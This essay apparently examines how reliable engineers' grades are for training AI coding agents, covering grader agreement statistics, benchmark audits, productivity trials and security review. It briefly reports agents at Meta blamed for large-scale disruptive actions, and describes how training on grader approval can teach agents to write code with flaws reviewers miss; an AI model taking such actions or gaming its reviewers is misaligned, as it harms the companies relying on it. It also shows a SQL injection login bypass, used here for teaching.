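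Suppose a small open-source library has a function called `get_user` that creates a new account whenever it can't find an existing one. A developer asks an agent to fix the misleading name. The agent renames the function `get_or_create_user`, updates all fourteen calls to it in the project, and deletes the old name, and every test passes.

A reviewer from a company with one big codebase approves the patch, which renames a function without keeping the old name. In her experience, every call to a function is in the codebase, and the build or the tests will fail if the agent has missed one. If the agent had kept the old name, she would have asked for its removal as dead code, because someone might use it again.

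The library's maintainer rejects the same patch. Thousands of other projects call `get_user` from code he can't see or edit, and their calls will fail when they upgrade. He wants the old name to keep working for a few more releases and print a warning, so that people have time to switch.

Both reviewers are right about the code they know, but their grades would train the agent in opposite directions. If two of the agent's four attempts delete the old name and two keep it, the company reviewer's grades push the agent towards deleting the name, and the maintainer's push it equally hard towards keeping it. The project's own tests can't settle the disagreement, because the code that breaks is in other people's projects. Collecting more grades from the same company won't help either if its engineers share the habit.

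A careful company engineer might grade differently if she knew about the outside users. Google's guidance on managing dependencies distinguishes between code that an organisation controls and code that it doesn't. Even inside Google, when a function has very many callers, engineers often add the new version first, move the callers over gradually and delete the old version last. The company can easily fix part of the problem by telling graders who uses the code and giving them the project's written rules. FrontierCode already gives each agent the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. For the unwritten rules, the company needs people who work on such projects.

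The reward model also needs information about the kind of project it is scoring. If its input is only the patch, and most of its graders come from companies like Google and prefer deletion, it will score deletion higher everywhere, including in projects where deletion does harm. If the input also includes who depends on the code, the model can learn to score deletion differently for each kind of project.

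How much this matters depends on who will use the agent. Meta's standards suit an agent that works only on Meta's code. But Meta has released Muse Code to outside developers, many of whom will also work on private company code, though without Meta's libraries or habits.

### The advantages employees keep

Employees are well placed to judge their own company's private code because they know why an odd-looking workaround is there and which other teams rely on it. Customers have the same advantage with their own projects, and they may work with the agent's code long enough to discover that its design was poor. However, the company that trained the agent seldom hears what they discover.

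Secrecy is another reason to keep the work in-house. The Next Web reports that Meta had to freeze some of its AI data work after a breach put training secrets at risk. In 2025, Fortune covered reports that contractors working on Meta's AI could see private information that users had shared with its chatbots. Meta responded that it limits what personal information contractors see and that its access policies also apply to employees. But employees leak too, and Zuckerberg's comparison of employees with contractors became public through a recording of an internal meeting. An engineer who leaves for a rival also takes knowledge of the training work with them.

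The chance to question the grader may be the most valuable advantage. Experts often can't explain their judgements, but careful interviews can reveal how they make them. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to create a training programme.

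A company could interview its engineers in the same way about particular patches they had rejected, turn the cues they describe into rubric criteria, and test those criteria on old patches whose later faults it knows. Cognition did some of this with outsiders. FrontierCode's maintainers had to write down their reason for each criterion, produce four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores separated them, and discuss the result with Cognition's researchers. Contractors can also explain their standards if the company pays for their time, but employees are easier to go back to when a grade looks strange months later.

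## How far engineers agree with one another and with themselves

Reliability is how consistently different engineers judge the same work, and how consistently one engineer judges it on two occasions. Accuracy is how often those judgements are right. Judgements can be reliable without being accurate. For example, a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent, and two reviewers who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other when they apply it.

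Low reliability does limit accuracy, though. If every patch is either fit to merge or not, then when two reviewers disagree about a patch, one of them must be wrong. Two reviewers who disagree about 26 patches in 100 therefore make at least 26 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most 87%.

### Allowing for chance

A percentage of agreement means little without knowing how often the reviewers would have agreed by luck. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80% of patches and give the same verdict on 74% of them. For 100 patches, the verdicts are:

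| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 67 | 13 |
| First reviewer rejects | 13 | 7 |

If their verdicts had nothing to do with the patches, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from chance towards perfect agreement:

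κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The bottom row of the table shows how weak this agreement is, because the second reviewer rejects only 7 of the 20 patches that the first rejects, and chance would give 4.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both reviewers accepted half of all patches, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, warn that measures like kappa underestimate agreement when most work gets the same grade. Looking at both the percentage and kappa is safest.

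### Agreement between programmers

Programmers agree fairly well when they can run the code. The two experts who rejudged votes for Zhuo and colleagues had to run both programs in each comparison and decide within ten minutes. Their 83.2% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.67. In many of their disagreements, both programs ran but handled input or error messages differently.

Agreement is much lower on the quality of the code. In *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), two developers independently scored 56 pieces of AI-generated work on eleven qualities, each from 0 to 2. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the code ran, 0.30 for whether it did what the user had asked, 0.16 for how much repair it needed, 0.07 for robustness and 0.00 for readability. The weighted average was 0.34, even though the researchers had revised the scoring guide in rounds to improve the developers' agreement.

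The kappa of zero for readability may overstate how much the two developers disagreed. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one grader gives every item the same score, and both developers stayed within a point of the reference score that a third person later assigned. They may have seen little difference in readability between the pieces of work. Even then, an agent would learn almost nothing about readability from their scores.

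Experienced developers also disagree about which review comments are useful. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to label 60 comments that an AI reviewer had made on changes to open-source Python projects. The developers labelled each comment as identifying a known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise. Pairs of developers agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. If each comment had one right label, the pair at 48% could not have averaged more than 74% accuracy. One comment warned that the new code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported any. Whether that warning is useful or noise depends on whether the project did support them, which the comment left open.

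Some of these figures are close to those from the early days of training on human preferences. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. OpenAI had screened and trained its labellers, but they mostly compared ordinary text, so their agreement rates don't show how well engineers agree about code.

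When both programs are correct and differ only in style, engineers can barely agree on which is better. The experts in the study by Mokhova and colleagues rated each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked uniformly at random. For pairs that differed in their number of comments, the experts' average difference was 1.93. The experts did not use all six ratings equally often, so 1.94 is only a rough comparison, but a company that asked one engineer about comments would mainly learn that engineer's own preferences.

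### The same engineer on two occasions

The best evidence on whether software professionals agree with themselves comes from estimating effort, not from grading code. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) paid seven experienced consultants to estimate how many hours each of 60 programming tasks would take them. The consultants made their estimates in three sessions, about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, giving 42 pairs of estimates.

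The researchers compared each consultant's two estimates for the same task by measuring how much larger the higher one was than the lower. Estimates of 10 and 15 hours, for example, differ by 50%. The average difference was 71% and the median was 50%. One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours the first time and 30 the second. Every consultant gave at least one pair of estimates in which the higher was at least double the lower. The researchers only assumed that nobody recognised the repeated tasks, but anyone who did would probably have tried to repeat their earlier answer, so the true inconsistency would be larger than the measured one.

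The two sets of estimates still had a correlation of 0.7, so the consultants were much better at telling large tasks from small ones than at giving the same task a consistent number. If grading works in a similar way, a company should have one engineer grade all the attempts at a task in one sitting. Suppose four attempts are equally good, but a strict engineer gives two of them 5 out of 10 and a lenient one gives the other two 7. The training program subtracts the group's average of 6, which leaves two attempts at −1 and two at +1, and the agent learns from a difference that comes only from the graders. If either engineer had graded all four, every attempt would have ended up at zero.

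Messer and colleagues directly tested whether 28 computing students, most of whom had never graded before, would grade the same code consistently. The students marked first-year Java projects for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, and one project appeared twice. Of the 22 students who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Professionals may well be more consistent, but none of these studies tested them this way.

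METR (2026) came closest to measuring whether engineers agree with themselves. Besides AI patches, its maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may not reflect inconsistency, since someone else may have approved the original patch or the project's standards may have changed. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected these human ones.

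### Why graders disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A tired or hurried engineer misreads a patch and might give the opposite verdict the next day. Some comes from an unclear rubric, which leads careful people to answer different questions. For example, Mokhova and colleagues found that people judging a program's efficiency could be thinking of either its average speed or its worst case. The rest comes from real differences in taste or priorities, as when one engineer wants the shortest code and another wants every step spelled out.

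Engineers may disagree because they grade carelessly, because the rubric is unclear, or because they want different things. A company can check for carelessness by having them grade some patches twice. If two engineers each repeat their own verdict 95% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, carelessness can't explain the gap, because careless graders would also contradict themselves. The company could then rewrite the rubric and have them grade again. If agreement rises, the old wording was unclear, and if it stays at 60%, the engineers probably want different things.

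Taste accounts for much of the disagreement in general chatbot data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of more than 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by several people. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs. The length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of them, an ambiguous request in about a fifth, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

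These categories describe how the answers differed, so they can't show whether a particular annotator was paying attention. The proportions are probably different for code, because code more often has a right answer. But the finding undermines the usual assumption that a grader who disagrees with the others has made a mistake.

### Several graders per item

The standard remedy for carelessness is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

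0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If graders are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five 94%. The third vote matters only when the first two graders disagree, which happens for 32% of items. A company that calls in the third grader only for those items gets the same result and pays for an average of 2.32 grades per item instead of three. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since no number of votes will catch a defect that every grader misses.

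The same arithmetic does harm when the graders disagree over taste, because adding more graders makes a mild split look like near-agreement. Suppose 60% of a company's engineers prefer short functions and 40% prefer longer, more explicit ones. A majority of three randomly chosen engineers will favour the short version 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 99 about 98%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on individual choices would learn a difference of about 0.4 between the two styles, while one trained on the majority verdicts of 99 engineers would learn a difference of almost 4.

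Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, using one combined score for each answer. The model scored the two answers in hotly disputed pairs almost as far apart as those in agreed pairs. The average gap was 1.57 points when no annotator had dissented from the majority's choice, and 1.34 points when annotators had strongly preferred opposite answers. For pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it was 0.86.

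Training on everyone's separate labels did not solve the problem, because a single score can be the same whether people are split into two firm camps or all unsure. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model predict a range of likely scores for each answer. Given one pair of answers that people disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the new models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard ones to identify the disputed pair. A company could use such a model to find where its engineers disagree, then either leave those points out of the reward or let each project's own rules decide them.

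### Weighting the graders

A majority vote counts every grader equally, so weaker graders can outvote a better one. If one engineer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right only 79% of the time. The company would do better to use the first engineer's verdict alone.

The Dawid–Skene method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, estimates each grader's accuracy when the right answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and counts how often each grader departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It estimates a separate rate for each type of mistake, so it can account for an engineer who rarely approves bad code but often rejects good code.

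In the simplest case, where good and bad patches are equally common and a grader with accuracy a makes both types of mistake equally often, the weight is

ln(a / (1 − a))

That gives the engineer who is right 90% of the time a weight of 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each. The best engineer outvotes the other two even when they agree with each other, so the combined verdict is right 90% of the time. Estimating these weights requires graders who have graded many of the same items, so a company that gets one grade per patch can't use this method.

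The method also assumes that each item has one true answer and that graders make mistakes independently. If most graders share a mistake, the method treats it as the true answer and gives less weight to the person who noticed the problem. For example, the maintainer of a public library, grading alongside engineers from a company with one big codebase, would keep voting against deleting old function names because outside code may still use them. Dawid–Skene would rate him a poor grader. Tasks with known answers can expose some of these errors, but only where a company is sure of the answer.

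### Clearer rubrics

A rubric can reduce the disagreement that comes from people answering different questions, but it doesn't ensure agreement. The students in the study by Messer and colleagues all used the rubric from the original course, yet their agreement on correctness averaged 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and was below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most projects received high grades, which lowers alpha, but that doesn't explain why students graded the repeated project inconsistently.

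Jönsson and Svingby's review of 75 studies, cited by Messer and colleagues, found that rubrics can make grading more reliable if they deal with separate aspects of the work, are specific to the task, and come with worked examples or training. For code, engineers can more easily agree on "does the patch keep the old function name working for outside callers?", which they can check, than on "is this maintainable?", which depends heavily on the grader's judgment. But the narrower question covers only one part of maintainability, so a company that keeps only the criteria its engineers agree on may end up reliably measuring only what is easy to check.

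### The screening of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI combined several of these remedies when it built SWE-bench Verified. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. To take part, they had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully, and they received detailed feedback as they learned. Three developers then separately graded each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was, and again on whether its tests would reject valid solutions.

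OpenAI used the most severe of the three grades rather than the majority grade, and discarded any problem with a 2 or a 3. If each developer spots 80% of unfair tests and their errors are independent, this rule catches 99.2% of them. But if each also wrongly objects to 20% of fair tests, the rule discards 49% of those. OpenAI accepted that risk and filtered out 68.3% of the problems.

The screening helped. GPT-4o, using the best agent program OpenAI tried, solved 33.2% of the 500 problems in the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests the developers had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

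But the later audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that many unfair tests had got through. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every objection. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

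The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, and a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a reference to release notes describing a required parameter that was otherwise unstated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, which fits the 16% better than the audit's headline figure.

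Ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain how 82 faulty problems got past all three developers who checked them. In 2024, the developers flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 problems, about 1,040, for unfair tests. If each developer had independently caught 80% of such faults, only eight or nine faulty problems would have been missed by all three. For 82 to be missed, either each developer overlooked about 42% of the faults, or the three often overlooked the same ones. The reviewers may also have used different standards for a serious fault in the two reviews.

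It seems likely that many faults remained because reviewers tended to miss the same ones. To see that a test is unfair, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that the test would reject, which is hard once she has understood the intended fix. In 2026, OpenAI used o3's failed attempts to choose which problems to review again. A fourth developer in 2024 would have caught some of the remaining faults, but probably fewer than if reviewers' mistakes were independent.

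The absence of objections from three careful reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a test is fair. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in the same article, but by July it had found widespread faults in that set too. A company whose engineers write training tasks could have several strong models attempt each task before using it, then ask engineers to read the attempts that failed the tests but look correct.

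## Whether an engineer's approval matches real results

Validity is how well a judgement tracks the quality that a company wants to measure. Two engineers' judgements can agree completely and still have no validity. Suppose both engineers review the same 100 patches, and both approve the same 80 and reject the same 20, which gives a kappa of 1. Their company merges all 100 anyway, and ten cause failures within six months. If eight of those ten were approved and two were rejected, the failure rate is 10% in each group, so the verdicts were useless for predicting failure. If two were approved and eight were rejected, the rates are 2.5% and 40%, and the same verdicts would have been very useful. Agreement is identical in both cases, so the company has to track what happens to the patches to tell them apart.

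The company also has to decide what approval should predict. It might want code that behaves correctly, code that other engineers can easily change later, time saved, or fewer incidents (outages, data leaks and other failures that engineers have to drop their work to fix). These goals can conflict. An agent that writes 400 lines of correct but repetitive code may save an engineer two hours today but add five hours to her colleagues' work over the next year. If she approves the patch, she has weighed these goals without saying how, and a company that trains on her approval doesn't know which goal it is rewarding.

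### Whether the agent saves time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, showed that experienced programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

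The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

Outside experts made worse forecasts. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. All three groups wrongly predicted that AI would save time.

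The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. The times that proved them wrong came from their own records of how long they spent on each task. A company that wants to know whether its agent saves time should therefore have engineers log their hours on comparable tasks with and without it, and give little weight to their overall impression.

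Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this caused the slowdown. Less effort is a real benefit, but an engineer who approves of an agent for that reason may still be wrong about whether it saves her time.

Records of use can mislead in the same way. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. If they had accepted 40% and a company had scored the outputs with Cursor's formula for edit suggestions, the average score would have been 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15. The company would have recorded a benefit even though its engineers lost time. The accepted outputs may well have saved time, but the formula omits the time engineers spent requesting, reading and discarding the rejected ones.

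The trial measured what the developers believed about a tool, not how they graded particular patches. An engineer could misjudge her own speed and still recognise a bug. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against rewarding an agent for seeming helpful than against rewarding it based on a careful review of its code.

### The second trial

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true gain is probably larger because of who took part and which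 tasks they submitted.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% on eight of them and 60% on the other two. Her true average saving is 20%, but the trial measures only 10% if she withholds the two tasks where AI helps most.

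METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that prohibited it. Others ran an agent in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, found that assumptions chosen to favour large hidden gains raised the estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%.

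The earlier finding about self-perception still stands, because a developer can gain time and be wrong about how much. METR's account of the second trial doesn't compare the developers' beliefs with their measured times, so the gap may have narrowed or widened since early 2025. Companies still rely on such beliefs. In a survey Anthropic ran among its own staff in late 2025, employees reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They also merged more pull requests per day, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, points out that this measures the volume of output, not productivity. The 50% figure may be right, but the engineers' own estimates can't confirm it.

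The choices that distorted the second trial also distort a company's records of daily use, but in the opposite direction. Engineers tend to give an agent the work they expect it to do well and do the rest themselves. A high approval rate partly reflects their skill in choosing tasks, and it may fall when customers give the agent work that the engineers would have done themselves.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

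A decision to merge code is closer to a real result than a feeling of having saved time, because code is no use to a project until someone merges it. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the human-written patches that the maintainers also rejected, their acceptance rate for AI patches was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

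Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared much less capable when maintainers judged its work than when tests were the standard. It could pass the tests on about half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but it met the maintainers' standard half the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes.

When a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't fix the bug or breaks another feature, another engineer can write a test to check that reason. There is no such test for whether the code is too wordy or ignores the project's conventions. The gap between tests and maintainers varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project's standards or from one strict reviewer.

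The maintainers' reviews of the 47 human-written patches suggest that many rejections were over small problems. They accepted only 68% of these patches, but when METR asked how close each one was to being fit to merge, the average answer was 90%, and about 85% of the patches scored 80% or more. A company that asks only for a yes or a no loses this information. The AI patches didn't do much better on this scale, though. Even when METR counted every patch that scored above 80% as a success, the models' success rate was still roughly half their success rate on the tests.

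The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, since they would never have to maintain what they accepted. They worked on private copies of their projects, without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is meant to turn the maintainer's decision into a repeatable score. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than those of the first version and have 43% more blocking criteria. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. One new group of criteria tests thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the patch has to fix both.

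At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. Maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge 45.5% of its patches, because the score also depends on how many lesser criteria each successful patch meets. The share of patches that pass every blocking criterion can't be lower than the score and is probably higher. No maintainer reads the models' patches. Programs check some of the maintainers' criteria, and a language model judges qualities such as readability, as Lu and colleagues explained when they introduced the benchmark. The score is therefore a prediction of what a maintainer would decide.

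Stricter criteria can change which model looks better. SWE-2 came third of the eight models that Cognition compared on version 1.1, but sixth on version 2.0. The tasks also changed between versions, so the stricter criteria may not fully explain the drop.

A maintainer's decision to merge a patch is a better sign than passing tests that the project can use it today. Maintainers notice faults that the tests miss, and in ordinary work they have to maintain the code they accept. But a merge decision is still an opinion about the future. In the FrontierCode task about warning messages, the maintainer objected to working code because someone might later change where the warnings go. The objection will prevent a bug only if someone makes that change. The maintainer may well be right to insist, since the better version takes almost no effort to write, but so far his experience is the only evidence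 for the objection.

Past merges also contain mistakes. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition doesn't say how many of those changes were faulty, but its checks frequently found subtle cases that the original code handled badly. In one project, an AI agent working on the audit found a security vulnerability in code that maintainers had merged. Training an agent to copy that merge would have rewarded it for reproducing the vulnerability.

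METR adds that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. An agent's acceptance rate could then rise even if its work didn't improve.

### What happens across whole companies

If approving more patches meant getting more useful software, companies that adopted coding agents should be finishing much more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tests this with records from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers, from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the study compares changes at firms that had adopted it with changes over the same months at firms that had not. If output rose by 15% in the first group and 5% in the second, for example, the study would attribute the 10-point difference to AI. This assumes that, without AI, output would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

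After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But when Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that teams marked as complete, they found only small increases that could have been due to chance. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to have become larger, so a change in task size probably isn't hiding an improvement.

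The delay came in code review, which took longer and produced more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, also reports that developers with AI tools write much more code, but the amount of new software they release doesn't rise as much because work still has to pass through people.

Reviewers were still asking for changes, so approval had not become automatic, which is encouraging for a company that wants to train on its engineers' reviews. But the figures can't show whether the reviewers were right. They may have found more faults because agents write worse code, needed more explanation because no colleague had written the code, or distrusted code they knew came from an AI. To find out, someone would have to compare how much trouble the code caused before and after each revision. A completed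 task isn't proof of value either, since a person decides when to mark it complete and users may never need the result.

Incident figures are closer to the outcome companies care about. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. If reviewers approve most of what gets merged, the rise in incidents per pull request means approval has become a weaker sign of safe code. *Vibe Coding* does not compare these teams with similar teams that didn't use AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

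Meta's own figures, from a Reuters investigation into Project OT summarised by The Next Web, show how much a company's measured progress depends on what it counts. Over a year, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%. Meta declined to comment on these numbers.

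Suppose Meta had made 100 code changes, released 100 features and had 100 incidents in the first year. The next year it would have made 320 changes, released 136 features and had 140 incidents. Incidents per change fell by 56%, but incidents per feature rose by 3%. The first ratio may have fallen only because agents made many small or unnecessary changes, not because the quality of approved code improved. The figure for code changes also includes only internal platforms and infrastructure, while the other counts may cover different parts of the company, so neither ratio measures quality precisely.

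The figures also can't show how much of the rise in incidents was due to AI. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, links Meta's outages to the layoffs and transfers, which removed people who knew how particular systems worked. That is plausible but probably not the full explanation. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs as early as March, before the transfers and the May layoffs, and an internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta's figures also don't show whether anyone reviewed the changes behind the incidents, or who did. They are a good reason not to reward an agent for the number of changes it gets merged, but they provide little evidence about the judgement of an engineer who reads a patch carefully.

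### Checking graders against later events

To test its graders directly, a company has to link each verdict to what later happened to the same code. It could record whether the patch was reverted, needed an urgent fix or contributed to an incident, and how long the next engineer took to change it. If the patches a grader approved do no better on one of these measures than the patches she rejected, her approval is a poor predictor of that outcome, however experienced she is.

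The main difficulty is that rejected patches usually aren't merged, so the company can't tell whether they would have caused incidents. Suppose 3% of the patches an engineer approves cause incidents. If 3% of the patches she rejects would have caused them too, her reviews prevented no more incidents than rejecting the same number at random would have.

A company can avoid this problem by testing its graders on old patches with a known history, and it can use the same patches to train them. METR's 47 human-written patches would suit such a test. If the 15 or so that the maintainers rejected had needed more fixes over the years than the ones they accepted, that would be evidence that the maintainers had seen real faults. METR reports no such comparison, and 47 patches would reveal only a large difference.

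Serious outcomes are rare, so a useful test needs many patches. Suppose 2% of the patches an engineer approves cause incidents, compared with 4% of those she rejects. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 1,140 patches of each kind. At 20 patches a day, she would have to grade for more than five months. Reverts are more common, so a test based on them needs fewer patches. If 10% of the approved patches and 20% of the rejected ones are reverted, about 200 of each are enough. A company can therefore check individual engineers' grades against reverts, but it will usually have to pool grades from many engineers to check them against incidents.

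Checking an engineer's approvals against later results requires working out which patch caused each problem. An outage may result from two changes that were each harmless alone, or from a sudden rise in traffic that exposes a fault several years old. An engineer may revert good code because a customer changed their mind. Heavily used code will also produce more problem reports than equally bad code that hardly anyone runs. Comparing patches of similar size in the same part of the product removes some of these differences, and an engineer who investigates an incident can record which change caused it. However, her conclusion is also a human judgement, and it could be biased if she already knows who approved the patch.

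Slow results are of limited use as a direct reward, because by the time a design proves hard to maintain, the company may have replaced the model that wrote it. The company can still use the results to learn which graders and rubric criteria predict trouble, and give those more weight when it trains the next model. But a long record without incidents doesn't prove that code is safe, because a vulnerability causes no incident until somebody finds it.

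## Security flaws that engineers miss

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owners didn't intend, such as hand over other people's data. A vulnerable program usually works correctly in normal use, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the flaw.

A tired engineer may let through a flaw that a colleague would notice, but a blind spot is a kind of defect that most graders miss. Because they repeatedly approve code with the same defect, training on their approval teaches the agent to write more of it.

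A login page shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent writes the following line, which asks a database for the account that matches the name and password a visitor has typed:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password_hash = '" + hash + "'"
```

The line builds the database command by joining pieces of text. If Ana types her name and the right password, the database finds her account and she gets in. If the password is wrong or the name is unknown, it finds nothing. The team's tests cover these three cases, and all the tests pass. The code is also short, and its names are clear.

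Now a visitor types `admin' --` as the name. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the two hyphens tell the database to ignore the rest of the line, including the password check. The database returns the administrator's account, and the visitor is in without a password. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the command. To prevent it, the agent only had to pass the visitor's text separately:

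```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?", (name, hash))
```

The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a name, never as part of the command. Both versions behave the same way for Ana, so the team's tests give them the same reward. A test with a customer called O'Brien would have exposed the flaw in the first version by accident, because the apostrophe breaks the command.

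### How many flaws reviewers find

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some of them did better partly because they were more willing to flag code as vulnerable.

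In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested reviewers who, unlike those developers, did not know what they were looking for. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, and did not mention security. For 80 of the reviewers, the code built a database command by joining text, as in the login example. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking that it was positive, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. For example, a request for −5 days of leave might add five days to the user's balance.

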